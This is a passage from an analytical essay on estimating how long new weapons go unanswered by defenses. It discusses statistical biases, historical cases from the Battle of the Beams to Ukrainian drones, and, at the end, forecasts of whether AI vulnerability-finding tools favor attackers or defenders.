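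That evidence against the assumption is weaker than it looks, because the United States did not try very hard to stop a large attack during most of those years. In *Defending America*, Trachtenberg (2025) complains that American policy stayed much the same after the treaty ended, and that the Obama administration continued to rule out defenses against Russia and China. Still, the United States tried to build a defense against small attacks and has not produced a reliable one, which suggests that technical difficulties would have kept the window open for a long time anyway.

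An armistice can bias the result in either direction. Mustard gas had been in use for 16 months without an adequate defense when the First World War ended. If peace comes while a weapon is still doing great harm, the window might otherwise have stayed open for decades. But an attacker may agree to an armistice because its best weapon has stopped working, in which case the window was about to close. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* warns that nobody can test whether competing events are independent, since the data never include what would have happened next.

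A historian can at least calculate the lowest and highest possible shares of windows still open after 30 years. In the invented set of seven, the share is 14 percent if the window that the war cut off would otherwise have closed immediately, and 29 percent if it would never have closed. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 19 percent. This range is tolerable with only one doubtful case, but a real list with many treaties and armistices could have a range too wide to be of much use.

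The alternative, cumulative incidence, counts the windows that actually closed for each reason. By year 30 a defense had closed five of the seven windows, or 71 percent, the end of a war had closed 14 percent, and 14 percent were still open. The Kaplan-Meier estimate implies that defenses would have closed 81 percent. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, researchers have interpreted such estimates as applying to an ideal world without the competing events. A historian describing the past should prefer the 71 percent, but a planner facing a threat that no peace treaty is likely to remove needs the 81 percent, which depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

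## Why famous cases give a skewed sample

The Kaplan-Meier estimate and its alternatives all start from a finished list of windows, and that list usually comes from the cases that military historians have found worth writing about. Such lists nearly always include the sinking of the Eilat, but they rarely include a missile that its intended victims learned to jam before anyone fired it.

Even careful researchers pick dramatic cases. HERO's list of 18 weapons that changed the nature of warfare suited a study of how armies absorb such weapons, but it can't show how often a new weapon has that effect.

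### Choosing cases by their outcome

When researchers choose cases by the outcome they want to explain, political scientists call it selecting on the dependent variable. Barbara Geddes showed what goes wrong in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) by retesting some well-known arguments on wider sets of cases.

One of them was Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution. Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign military pressure helped cause nearly all revolutionary crises. Geddes started with defeats rather than revolutions. Among the Latin American countries that had the class structure and village life the theory required, she found eight cases in which a country had lost a war and also suffered invasion or lost territory. A revolution followed within twenty years in only one case, Bolivia's defeat of 1935.

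All three cases selected for revolution also had foreign pressure, but only one of the eight selected for defeat had a revolution. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, suspected that the causes of revolution differ from place to place. If they do, the test is not quite fair to Skocpol, but it still shows that the result depends on whether the search starts from revolutions or defeats.

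A historian who collects ten battles in which a new weapon routed an unprepared army has the same problem. All ten are disasters because the historian was looking for disasters. The historian can't tell from these battles whether armies adopted 20 new weapons in the period, half of which led to disaster, or 500, of which only 2 percent did.

The selection can also be indirect. Several scholars had argued that repressing labor helps poor countries grow. Geddes found that repression went with growth in seven East Asian countries, where it accounted for 56 percent of the variation. In a much larger set of developing countries, it accounted for 7 percent, and the slope was slightly negative. Collier and Mahoney disputed some of her codings and thought the two results were closer than they looked. East Asia was growing unusually fast, so choosing the region had much the same effect as choosing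 countries for their growth rates. In military history, choosing a famous theater can skew a sample in the same way. The Western Front is famous largely because attacks on it failed for years, so a sample of its battles will make defense look strong.

Extreme cases can mislead about causes as well as frequencies. Collier and Mahoney illustrated this with a graph in which the outcome rises by 0.77 for every one-point increase in the main cause. When they kept only the cases with high outcomes, the slope fell to 0.18. A case with a low score on the main cause gets into the high group only if something else has pushed its outcome up, so unusual circumstances are more common in that group.

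Suppose the lag depends mostly on how early the defender started work. Among windows that lasted more than twenty years, nearly all the defenders who started early will also have had some bad luck, so starting early will look unimportant. A historian who studies these cases closely will find the bad luck, perhaps an obstinate minister, and may conclude that obstinate ministers keep windows open. Collier and Mahoney warned against this kind of generalization, and added that studying each case more closely does not cure the bias, because the sample is still unrepresentative.

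The year a study ends can matter in a similar way. Geddes criticized an essay on Chilean inflation whose coverage ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation, and showed that the low inflation did not last. Collier and Mahoney replied that the author had hedged his conclusion, and that a badly timed ending causes error but not bias, because it can mislead in either direction. Histories of weapons run the same risk, especially one written in March 1991, when generals were praising the Patriot missile.

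### How wars favor long windows

A sample can be skewed even if nobody chooses the cases for their drama. Long windows are easier to notice, so they are over-represented, which is called length bias. *The screening mammography paradox* describes this bias in medicine. A slow-growing breast tumor spends longer in the stage when a mammogram can detect it but the patient has no symptoms, so screening finds slow tumors more often than fast ones. The article compares this to seeing a shooting star, which probably has a longer arc than most because longer arcs are easier to catch.

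Historians remember a vulnerability window only if a war starts during it, because otherwise nobody uses the weapon against an enemy who can't yet counter it. Suppose that windows last 5 years on average and follow an exponential distribution, so a window that has lasted nine years is as likely to close in the next year as a new one is. Suppose also that wars start at random, one every 20 years on average. The chance that at least one war starts during a window of *x* years is then 1 − e^(−x/20).

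| Length of window | Chance that a war starts inside it |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% |
| 5 years | 22% |
| 10 years | 39% |
| 20 years | 63% |
| 40 years | 86% |

Each window can be treated as a race between a war and a defense. Defenses arrive at a rate of 1/5 per year and wars at a rate of 1/20, so one or the other arrives at a rate of 1/4 per year, which takes 4 years on average. That is also the average length of the windows historians remember, which are those where the war comes first. These make up 1/20 ÷ 1/4 of all windows, or one in five.

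The first event, whether the defense or the war, comes after an average of 4 years. If it is the defense, the window closes and historians forget it. If it is the war, the window stays open for another 5 years on average, because the expected time remaining in an exponential window doesn't depend on its age. The remembered windows therefore average 4 + 5 = 9 years. This agrees with the 5-year average assumed at the start, since one-fifth of the windows average 9 years and four-fifths average 4.

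In general, let *a* be the mean window times the war rate, here 5 × 1/20 = 0.25. The share of windows that historians remember is *a*/(*a* + 1), and the average length of those windows is

mean × (*a* + 2)/(*a* + 1).

With these numbers, it is 5 × 2.25/1.25 = 9 years. The next table keeps the true average at 5 years and varies how often wars start.

| Average time between wars | *a* | Share remembered | Average remembered window |
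|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.05 | 5% | 9.8 years |
| 20 years | 0.25 | 20% | 9.0 years |
| 5 years | 1 | 50% | 7.5 years |
| 1 year | 5 | 83% | 5.8 years |

When wars are frequent, historians notice nearly every vulnerability window, and the bias almost disappears. As wars become rare, the average length of the recorded windows approaches twice the true average. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) derives this doubling for exponentially distributed lengths when the chance of noticing a window is strictly proportional to its length. A peaceful era therefore leaves fewer recorded windows and a more skewed sample.

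The bias can be much larger than a doubling if window lengths vary more than they would under an exponential distribution, while there would be no bias if every window lasted exactly 5 years. Suppose nine windows out of ten last 1 year and the tenth lasts 41. The average is still 5 years, but with a war every 20 years, the remembered windows average about 28 years, because a 41-year window is far more likely to contain a war than a 1-year window. Real lags probably vary a lot, since the cases so far range from days to decades.

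In the exponential example, counting from first use in combat happens to remove the bias, because the count starts when the war does and the remaining 5 years match the true average. This match depends on the shape of the exponential distribution. In the set with the 41-year window, remembered windows still average about 18 years when counted from the start of the war.

A historian who knew the war rate could try to correct the bias by giving more weight to the windows that were easier to miss. Each remembered one-year window would count about 20 times and each twenty-year window about 1.6 times. Arratia and colleagues recount that David Cox proposed a similar correction in 1969 for estimates of textile fiber length, because the pincers that pulled out the samples tended to miss short fibers. But a list of famous weapons might contain only one or two very short windows, and they would be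 weighted so heavily that an error of a few months in one could change the average substantially.

Another assumption in the model is that war doesn't hurry the defense, which is surely wrong, as the rushed changes to the Patriot before the Gulf War show. Weapons also spread faster in wartime. Hariri and Wingender found that states at war within ten years of a weapon's invention adopted it about two and a half years sooner than others, after allowing for fixed differences between countries and several other factors. Their data cover only weapons, but the same urgency presumably applies to defenses.

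If a war cuts the remaining 5 years to 1, the remembered windows average 5 years and all windows average 4.2, so most of the bias is gone. But a planner in peacetime should expect a longer wait than the remembered windows show after war began, because peace doesn't create the same urgency.

### The Battle of the Beams

Some very short windows are famous too. In 1940 German bombers began finding targets in Britain at night by following radio beams. Crews flew along one beam and released their bombs where a second beam crossed it. The British learned to interfere with the beams, the Germans brought in better systems, and the contest became known as the Battle of the Beams.

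The first system was Knickebein. R. V. Jones, a young physicist in Air Ministry intelligence, explained it at a meeting with Churchill in June 1940. According to the NSA, some at the meeting doubted that the Germans would need it, since British pilots managed without one. Jones suggested that the air force could find the beams, then jam them or transmit false ones. A search aircraft soon found two beams crossing over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made engines for British fighters, and British transmitters began to confuse the signal.

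The next system, X-Gerät, was more accurate, and it guided the aircraft that marked Coventry with flares on November 14, 1940. The British had tried to jam it with a tone of 1,500 hertz, but the German receivers had a filter that let through only 2,000 hertz. The British discovered the mistake by examining a set recovered from a bomber that crashed on the English coast on November 6. By one common account, the corrected jammers disrupted a raid on Birmingham on November 19. The British were ready for a third system, Y-Gerät, almost as soon as the Germans began to use it.

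The lag for X-Gerät was five days if the window opened at Coventry, and eleven months if it opened with a test flight over London in December 1939. Either way the lag was short, and a researcher looking for cases will find this one quickly. Very few weapons come already paired with a counter, but *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*, from the Royal Air Force Historical Society, has a glossary that matches jammers to beams, such as Aspirin to Knickebein and Benjamin to Y-Gerät.

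A dataset that treats each beam system as a separate weapon would get three short windows from one campaign, which can change an average a good deal. Suppose a researcher adds three such windows, of three months each, to a list of five remembered windows that average 9 years. The average falls to 5.7 years, fairly close to the true figure of 5 in the earlier example. The improvement is accidental, because the number of beam systems has nothing to do with how many short windows historians have forgotten.

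The three short windows also make Britain's position look better than it was. Jamming only partly countered night bombing, since crews could find a city as large as London without a beam, and the raids went on until the Germans moved their bombers east in May 1941. Coding the threat as night bombing gives a much longer window than any of the three.

The duel is so well documented partly because Jones told the story often and well. CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* reprints a lecture he gave in 1947, and *Journal 41*, from the same historical society, contains another from 1986. In the 1947 lecture he said that public statements about intelligence are very rare, because a service can hardly describe its successes without telling a potential enemy something useful. Other countries may have had contests just as quick that nobody was free to describe. Secrecy is also strongest for counters that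 are still in use, so recent windows will tend to look longer than they are.

### Missing weapons and missing witnesses

Far fewer people have heard of the V-3 than of the V-1 flying bomb or the V-2 rocket. It was a battery of very long guns that Germany built into a hillside at Mimoyecques, France, and aimed at London. British bombers wrecked the site in July 1944, before it had fired a shot at the city.

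A weapon that a defender counters before its first use has a vulnerability window of zero or less. Leaving these cases out makes length bias worse. Phosgene is in the record only because the Germans used it even though the British already had a helmet against it.

Weapons that failed are missing too. For most of the weapons in their data, Hariri and Wingender required widespread use to have shown that the weapon was better than its predecessors, which excludes failures by design. Whether failures belong on the list depends on the question. Suppose a country's rivals develop 20 new weapons, of which 8 fail, 4 are countered before their first use, and 8 each open a vulnerability window, lasting 5 years on average. Someone who asks how long an effective attack goes unanswered can leave out the failures and get an average of 3.3 years, or 5 years if they also leave out the weapons countered before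 use. A minister who hears that a rival is working on something new should include all 20, for an average of 2 years.

Leaving out windows that destroyed the defender skews the sample in the opposite direction. If a state or a people disappears before it finds a defense, the event is recorded as a conquest, usually in the conqueror's words, and is unlikely to appear in a history of countermeasures. The extreme case would be a weapon that killed everyone. No historian could find such a case in the record, whether the chance of one was 1 percent or 50 percent a century, so its absence is almost no evidence about the risk.

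The surviving record is also uneven. Levy drew on authorities who wrote in English, mainly about war on land, so his survey contains little about mines, torpedoes and submarines. HERO left out most Russian experience. This gap is especially serious for the tank, because the Soviet army's struggle against German armor, from the collapse of 1941 to the successful defense at Kursk in 1943, is probably the best evidence of how an army learns to stop tanks.

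Even the data on adoption partly reflect the interests of the great powers. For the years before 1950, Hariri and Wingender relied heavily on British, German and American intelligence reports and on the sales records of arms makers such as Krupp and Colt. Only 0.4 percent of the data is missing, but most of the gaps are in nineteenth-century Latin America.

### Could a dataset do better?

The obvious remedy is to start from a list of cases that were not chosen for their drama. Seshat's *Warfare variables (MilTech)* covers the equipment of past societies, and the Correlates of War arms data, which Hariri and Wingender introduced, cover modern states. *A Wiki-Based Dataset of Military Operations with Novel Strategic Technologies (MONSTr)* (Gannon and Chávez, 2023) covers American operations.

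| Dataset | Coverage | What it records | Does it date counters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshat | 377 past polities | Presence or absence of 49 kinds of military equipment, animals and fortifications | Covers some defenses, but not which weapon they answered |
| Correlates of War arms data | All but the smallest states, 1816–2023 | When each state adopted 29 kinds of arms | No |
| MONSTr | 313 US operations, 1989 to January 2021 | Means of force, dates, places, participants and casualties | No |

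Seshat is the only one of these datasets with much on defense. It has entries for moats, ramparts, helmets and several kinds of armor, and it records absences as well as presences, so it includes the uneventful cases that Geddes wanted. But an entry for a defense doesn't show whether it could withstand a particular weapon. Earth ramparts are thousands of years older than cannon. The one at Pisa mattered because it stood up to siege guns, and an entry marking earth ramparts as present doesn't record that. The dates are also too coarse to measure a lag of a few years, because many polities lasted for generations.

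The Correlates of War data have the best starting dates. For 95.5 percent of the pairings of a state and a weapon, Hariri and Wingender know the year of adoption, or know that it fell before or after the period they cover. But they wanted arms that states use offensively, and were originally interested in how governments repress their own people. They left out missile defenses, radar, ballistic missiles and everything naval, so the data would not help with the V-2 or the Styx. For air attack, the data list seven generations of aircraft as fighters, which are one of the main counters to bombing, but have no separate entry for bombers.

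MONSTr records what a military did, while the other two record what it had. Several older datasets give the whole twenty-year war in Afghanistan a single line, according to a Modern War Institute article by MONSTr's creators. MONSTr splits wars into operations and records how many days into the war each began. A researcher could use it to see whether a means of force, such as cruise missiles or drones, became rarer or costlier as a war went on. That might hint at a counter, but the variables that Gannon and Chávez list include nothing on what the enemy did to protect itself. The dataset also covers only one country, usually the stronger side, and because its entries come from Wikipedia, it may be missing operations that nobody thought notable enough to write up.

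None of these datasets lists the lags between weapons and their counters. The most promising way to use them is probably to start with the 29 arms in the Correlates of War data, search each weapon's history for a counter, and record the result, even if no counter was needed. This follows Collier and Mahoney, who suggest choosing cases by a suspected cause instead of by the outcome. The resulting sample would still leave out failed weapons, but nobody would have picked the cases for the length of their windows.

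With only 29 weapons, there is little reason to take a random sample instead of measuring them all. Collier and Mahoney caution that random sampling can cause as many problems as it solves when a study has only a few cases. In the exponential example, the average of five windows picked at random would typically miss the true 5 years by about 2.2 years. The average of five famous windows would be about 4 years too high, with random error on top of that. Adding more famous cases would shrink the random error but would not reduce the 4-year bias.

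### What hand-picked cases are good for

Case studies are still useful. Geddes herself called studies of selected cases ideal for working out in detail how something comes about. Collier and Mahoney objected to other methodologists' advice that researchers should simply avoid studies in which every case has the same outcome. They argued that when people know little about a subject, a close look at one or two cases may be more useful than a broad comparison by someone who doesn't understand any of the cases well.

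A single case can also refute a general claim. Even if the Battle of the Beams is unrepresentative, it disproves the idea that a defense always takes years. Some facts about how defenses work, such as whether the defender had measured the right tone, will never appear in a dataset because no one would think to include a variable for them.

The case plausibly suggests that obtaining the enemy's equipment speeds up a defense, and a historian could find other quick counters that seem to confirm this. Testing the idea requires looking for defenders who obtained a weapon and still could not stop it. For example, a V-2 crashed in Sweden in June 1944, and British experts had the wreckage weeks before the first rocket fell on London, but Britain never stopped the V-2.

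## Comparing windows from different eras

An average lag probably doesn't make sense, because a year allows more adaptation in some cases than in others. A government under attack can do in a month what would take it years in peacetime. An industry that brings out a new aircraft every few years also gets more chances to find a counter than one that spends decades on a single design.

A researcher can measure lags in calendar years, in years of war, or in generations of equipment. Alach (2008), in *Slowing Military Change*, collected dates for American fighters that show how much the number of calendar years per generation can vary. The P-51 went from first requirements to operations in two years, from 1940 to 1942, while the F-22 took 24 years, from 1981 to 2005. Wartime urgency explains only part of the difference, since the P-26 also took two years, from 1931 to 1933, when the United States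 was at peace.

Between 1949 and 1961 the United States brought the F-86, the F-104 and the F-4 into service. The F-22 alone took twelve years, from 1990 to 2002, to go from its prototype's first flight to its first squadron. A twelve-year vulnerability window therefore spanned two fighter generations if it opened in 1949, but less than one if it opened in 1990.

Counting only war years also has some justification. Bolton and Nagl, in *Innovation and Adaptation*, point out that armies at peace have to prepare for a kind of violence they can't fully replicate. *Adaptation War* (2025), a report by the American think tank SCSP, treats adaptation before, on the way into, and during a war as separate processes.

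The start of a war can be as hard to date as a breakthrough. According to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Ukrainian soldiers first used a small piloted drone to destroy a fixed-wing drone in February 2024. By then Ukraine had been at war for two years, counting from Russia's full-scale invasion, or for ten, counting from the seizure of Crimea. Bolton and Nagl think the casualties between 2014 and 2022 were high enough for those years to count as war.

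Years of war also differ in intensity, even along one front. A volunteer drone pilot told Matlack, Schwartz and Gill that outdated models still worked in the easier sectors (*Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, 2025). The same Russian countermeasures could make a drone useless in one place and barely affect it in another.

### How fast Ukraine and Russia adapt

Estimates of the pace of adaptation in Ukraine are mostly in weeks. Samuel Bendett of the research organization CNA concluded in the summer of 2025 that both sides were developing new drones and defenses every two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Mick Ryan heard on a visit in October 2025 that a new way of getting long-range drones past Russian air defenses could be out of date a week or two after it worked (CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*). Molloy,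 whose study for the Australian Army Research Centre runs to June 2026, found that long-range drones got major modifications every four to six weeks.

These figures measure how often people change their equipment or how long a trick keeps working, neither of which is quite a defensive lag. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) tracks a different interval, the time a new technology stays in service before something replaces it. That time fell from about seven months in 2022 to between four and six weeks in early 2025. In *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026), Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues counted eight phases in four years of aerial drone development, or about six months each. A drone generation in Ukraine is therefore about five weeks or six months long, depending on how large a change must be to count as a new generation.

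Actual windows in Ukraine vary much more than the cycles do. One of the shorter ones began in October 2025, when Russian units started advancing in vehicles under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine then fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras. CEPA reports that Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to about four by the end of the month. That suggests a lag of about two months, although the rate of advance also depends on the weather and many other factors.

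Fiber-optic drones have gone unanswered for far longer. The operator steers one through a thin glass cable that unspools behind it, so there is no radio link to jam. Molloy reports that a Ukrainian company built one in 2022, but 500 meters of cable cost $1,000. A Ukrainian radio specialist first documented Russian forces using them on March 7, 2024, and Ukraine had its own copy a week later. Ukrainian production increased sharply only by mid-2025, according to the Atlantic Council.

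Copying the drones doesn't count as countering them, because it protects neither side's soldiers. Troops can shoot the drones down with shotguns, especially where trees force them to fly slowly. But in February 2026 the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, wrote that there was still no reliable way to locate or neutralize the drones. By then the window had been open for 23 months, or about 20 five-week generations. Kostiuk and colleagues think these drones made the race between radio-controlled drones and jammers obsolete. Fast adaptation doesn't guarantee short windows, because the attacker adapts quickly too.

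The Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, shows the difference between a country at war and its neighbors. Its first publicly documented use in Ukraine was on September 13, 2022 (CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*). In May 2026 Ukraine intercepted 92 percent of Shaheds, according to Molloy, and in August Breaking Defense (2026) quoted an airpower specialist who called Ukraine's mobile air defense teams "increasingly successful." If a 92 percent interception rate is an adequate defense, the lag between first use and adequate defense was at most three years and eight months. That rate may not be adequate, because the drones that get through still do serious cumulative damage to the power supply.

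European governments had the same years to respond. Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen concluded in *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (February 2026) that these governments had failed to develop the counter-drone capabilities they needed. When Russian decoy drones entered Polish airspace in the autumn of 2025, the defenders used rockets that cost $1.2 million each.

A dataset should probably record calendar dates and note which years the defender was at war. Researchers can then calculate other measures of time from these records, but they cannot recover calendar dates from a lag recorded only as "three generations."

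### One submarine window or two

For submarines, when the clock starts and stops depends on what counts as one case. In February 1915 Germany began a submarine campaign against merchant ships around Britain. Britain adopted convoys in the summer of 1917, and by the end of that year monthly shipping losses had fallen to about half of their April peak. Germany began a second campaign in September 1939. In May 1943 it lost about 40 submarines and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes.

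| How a historian codes the submarine | Number of windows | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| One window, in calendar years | 1 | 28.3 years |
| One window, in war years | 1 | 7.5 years |
| Two windows | 2 | 2.9 and 3.7 years |

Nearly three-quarters of the 28.3 years were peacetime. Counting them in full makes the submarine look extremely hard to stop, but leaving them out assumes that navies learn nothing between wars. CEPA's article estimates that tactics and technology in Ukraine evolve about 12 times faster than the American development cycle. If one war year also equaled 12 peacetime years for submarines, the window would have lasted about nine war years. But that ratio comes from drone warfare, and nobody has measured one for navies.

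Counting the submarine as one window or two can change the average of a whole list. If seven other windows average 5 years, adding the submarine as one calendar window raises the average to 7.9 years, while adding it as two lowers it to 4.6 years.

The case for a single window is that convoys were only a partial counter, and the war ended before anyone learned whether submarines would overcome them. In 1937 the British Admiralty was wrongly confident that submarines could never again threaten the country as they had in 1917. The case for two windows is that German tactics had changed. Britain brought back convoys almost at once in 1939, but German submarines now hunted in groups and often attacked at night on the surface, where sonar was of little use. Stopping them took radar, long-range aircraft, codebreaking and many more escorts.

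Coding these as two windows seems better, because the old countermeasure had stopped working against a new method. But they are hardly independent evidence, since the same two countries fought over the same sea routes and Germany based its new tactics on its experience of the old convoys.

A researcher who splits the submarine case into several windows has to split every other case by the same rule, and in Ukraine that could produce a new window every couple of months. Suppose a list of eight historical windows averages 5 years, and the researcher adds 24 Ukrainian ones of two months each. The average drops to 1.4 years, and three-quarters of the windows now come from one war. Averaging the Ukrainian windows first and entering them as a single case gives 4.5 years. This is a reasonable compromise, although it loses information about how much lags vary within a war.

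### Is the lag constant?

None of this would matter much if the lag were about the same everywhere. *The Offence Sets the Agenda*, an AI-assisted essay published in July 2026 by the Norwegian air defense website Norsk Luftvern, makes roughly this claim. It argues that for a century, defenders have answered innovations five to ten years after attackers demonstrated them in combat. The essay is a useful example of the claim but not evidence for it, as its own cases show.

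| Threat | Start of the window | End of the window | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-1 | First attacks on London, 1944 | Successful defense, 1944 | Months |
| Nuclear bomber | Becomes the defining threat, about 1949 | First anti-aircraft missiles in service, 1953–57 | 4–8 years |
| Scud | Iraqi attacks, 1991 | New Patriot interceptor in service | About 10 years |
| Shahed | Large-scale use in Ukraine, 2022 | Manufacturers announce products, July 2026 | 4 years |

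The Scud's lag is ten years if counted from 1991, but about 40 years if counted from the missile's entry into service three decades earlier. The nuclear bomber's window, by contrast, opens when the threat matures, even without an attack. The Shahed's window ends at a trade show. Norsk Luftvern adds that useful numbers of the new weapons are still several years away, but ending the window there would ignore the defense that Ukraine already has. The V-1 doesn't fit at all. The explanation offered is that bombs were already falling on London, which implies that war changes the lag.

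The essay's explanation is more persuasive than its number. Western governments usually don't write a requirement until a threat has been proven in combat, then the project has to be funded, and then engineers need years to build the system. For a country at peace buying a large system, this could well take five or ten years, but that is no reason to expect the total to stay constant. Alach's fighters took anywhere from 2 to 24 years to go through much the same stages. The steady 20 years that the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization reported doesn't support a constant total either, because it is the time attackers take to learn.

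The military theorist J. F. C. Fuller made a stronger claim, that every improvement in weapons has eventually met a counter-improvement that made it obsolete. He called this the Constant Tactical Factor, in a passage reprinted in the Naval Submarine League's *Weapons and Submarines in Anti-Submarine Warfare*. The counter-improvement may come "slowly or rapidly," so only the sequence is constant, not the delay. This claim is much easier to defend than a fixed lag, but no open window can refute it, because a counter may still appear.

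Fuller's idea can suggest what kind of counter to expect. According to the League's article, an opponent facing America's long-range homing torpedoes would make its submarines quieter and harder to find. This would push the fighting to close range, though the article gives no estimate of when.

Fuller also thought that the pendulum kept pace with civilian progress, which implies that lags should be getting shorter. They seem to have shortened, from at least 50 years for siege guns to two months for the fog, but a list of closed windows would show this even if nothing had changed. A window that opened in 2016 and has already closed can't have lasted more than about ten years, while one that opened in 1450 could have lasted for centuries. Short windows from the fifteenth century are also less likely to have left a record. A fairer test is whether the share of windows that closed within five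 years has risen from one era to the next, counting every window that opened at least five years ago, including those still open.

### What eight windows can predict

Suppose a researcher settles all these questions and gets eight lags of 0.5, 0.6, 1.7, 2, 12.5, 15, 42 and 50 years. The longest of these invented lags is 100 times the shortest. Real lags are at least as varied. The 75 years that some historians give for siege artillery is more than 5,000 times the five days between the Coventry raid and the corrected jamming of X-Gerät.

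The arithmetic mean is 15.5 years, but it depends mostly on the two longest windows. When the lengths are this uneven, it is better to average their logarithms. In base 10, an increase of 1 in the logarithm means a window ten times as long. The average logarithm here is 0.70, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 5 years. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.8, which corresponds to a factor of about 6.

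The researcher can then calculate a 95 percent prediction interval, a range that should contain the next window's lag 95 percent of the time:

- Multiply the standard deviation, 0.8, by 2.365. This number comes from Student's *t* distribution. With a very large sample it would be 1.96, but eight cases give only a rough idea of the true spread.
- Multiply the result by √(1 + 1/8), or 1.061, because eight cases also give only a rough idea of the true average.
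- The answer is 2.007, which corresponds to a factor of about 102. Divide 5 years by 102 for the lower limit and multiply by 102 for the upper one.

The interval runs from about 18 days to about 500 years. Even the middle half of the predictions ranges from a little over 1 year to 20 years.

A planner facing a new weapon needs the prediction interval, which estimates how long the next window will last. The 95 percent confidence interval for the geometric mean is much narrower, at about 1 to 23 years, but it describes the typical window. More cases would narrow the confidence interval indefinitely but would do little to narrow the prediction interval. With an unlimited number of equally varied windows, the prediction interval would still run from 49 days to 185 years.

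The calculation assumes that the logarithms follow a bell curve. Eight cases can't confirm this, especially at the extremes, so the 500-year figure is not evidence that a window could last that long. Using plain years is worse because it gives an interval from minus 34 to plus 65 years. Logarithms rule out negative lags, but they also rule out a lag of zero, so the researcher has to leave out any weapon that met a working counter on its first day.

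The method also assumes that the eight windows are measured exactly, are independent, and come from the same population as the next window. Counting the submarine as two windows weakens the independence assumption, and length bias means the sampled windows are probably longer than most.

### Comparing only similar windows

The best reply is that such different cases should not have been pooled. Retuning a jammer is a tactical fix that a few people can make in days, while a radar network or a ring of bastioned fortresses is new infrastructure that takes years to build, even after everyone agrees on the design. A forecaster who compares only windows that closed by the same mechanism should get a narrower range.

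In the invented list, suppose that tactical fixes closed the four short windows and new infrastructure closed the four long ones.

| Windows in the sample | Geometric mean | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5 years | 18 days to about 500 years |
| Four tactical fixes | 1 year | 1 month to 12 years |
| Four infrastructure projects | 25 years | 2 years to about 300 years |

The upper limit of the full interval was about 10,000 times the lower limit. Splitting the cases into groups reduces that ratio to about 150 within each group. The reduction would be larger if each group had more than four cases, because having so few raises the *t* multiplier from 2.365 to 3.182.

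Finer categories soon widen the intervals. If the researcher divided the tactical fixes into two pairs, each as varied as the group of four, the multiplier would rise to 12.7. The interval for a pair with a geometric mean of 1 year would run from about eight minutes to more than 60,000 years. The researcher could instead assume that lags vary equally within every group and estimate the spread from all eight cases together. For the four tactical fixes, this narrows the interval to between 53 days and 7 years, but the assumption is hard to check with so few cases.

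SCSP quotes a related complaint that highly specific lessons from past wars rarely apply to a new case, while general ones are usually "so banal that they offer no insight." A forecaster can choose lessons between these extremes, but making them more widely applicable still makes them less informative.

A researcher who already knows the lags may also be inclined to classify a quick counter as a tactical fix. Each group would then have a narrow range of lags because of how the counters were sorted. In the invented list, every tactical fix is faster than every infrastructure project, which is suspiciously neat. It would be safer to have someone sort the counters from descriptions with the dates removed.

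Even if past windows are sorted perfectly by the mechanism that closed them, the mechanism for a current window is usually clear only after it closes. A forecaster who thinks a tactical fix and new infrastructure are equally likely has to combine the two groups, which widens the range again to between about two months and 160 years. Forecasts for fiber-optic drones now face this uncertainty. The defense could be as simple as better shotguns for every platoon, or it could be a network of sensors and interceptors along the whole front.

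## What the historical record can say about AI

Forecasts of how long AI will favor attackers have the same uncertainty as those for fiber-optic drones, because nobody yet knows what kind of counter will work. Several people have made forecasts anyway, and most of them appeal to history in some way.

The most detailed forecasts are about software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can misuse, an exploit is code that misuses it, and a patch is the maker's fix, which protects users only after they install it. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expected such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, after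 a transition that "may be tumultuous."

OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a limited "defenders' window" in which organizations can strengthen their systems before attacks get much worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure such as power grids. Some optimists answer that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, whatever the technology.

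| Forecast | Past cases behind it | What would count as the end |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues: defenders gain more eventually | One named tool, the fuzzer | A new equilibrium, with no date |
| OpenAI: defenders have a limited time to prepare | None | Attackers get similar models, probably within months |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: offense leads in biology and infrastructure | One, the Strategic Defense Initiative | An impermeable defense |
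| Optimists: the balance rarely changes | Three long trends | None, because they expect no lasting shift |

### Do the conclusions follow?

A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. When people first used fuzzers on a large scale, some feared that the tools would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, and according to Carlini and colleagues, they did. Fuzzers later became an important defensive tool, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz now run them on widely used open-source software. Carlini and colleagues forecast that language models will also help attackers at first and later become an important tool for defenders.

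The precedent of fuzzing can't be used to predict a date, because the lag depends on which fuzzer counts as the breakthrough. Barton Miller's students at the University of Wisconsin began fuzzing Unix programs in 1988, the popular fuzzer AFL came out in 2013, and Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016. The lag before OSS-Fuzz is 28 years counted from the students' work, or 3 counted from AFL.

We also can't tell from one success how often security tools end up helping defenders. Carlini and colleagues wrote that most of them have, but their claim would be much stronger evidence if they had listed the tools. Such a list should include Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that companies use to rehearse attacks on their own networks. Criminals use it too. For five years its main component was the malware that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant saw most often, according to Help Net Security's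 *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. That component appeared in more than a quarter of investigations in 2021 and 2 percent in 2025, either because defenders learned to catch it or because attackers switched to other tools.

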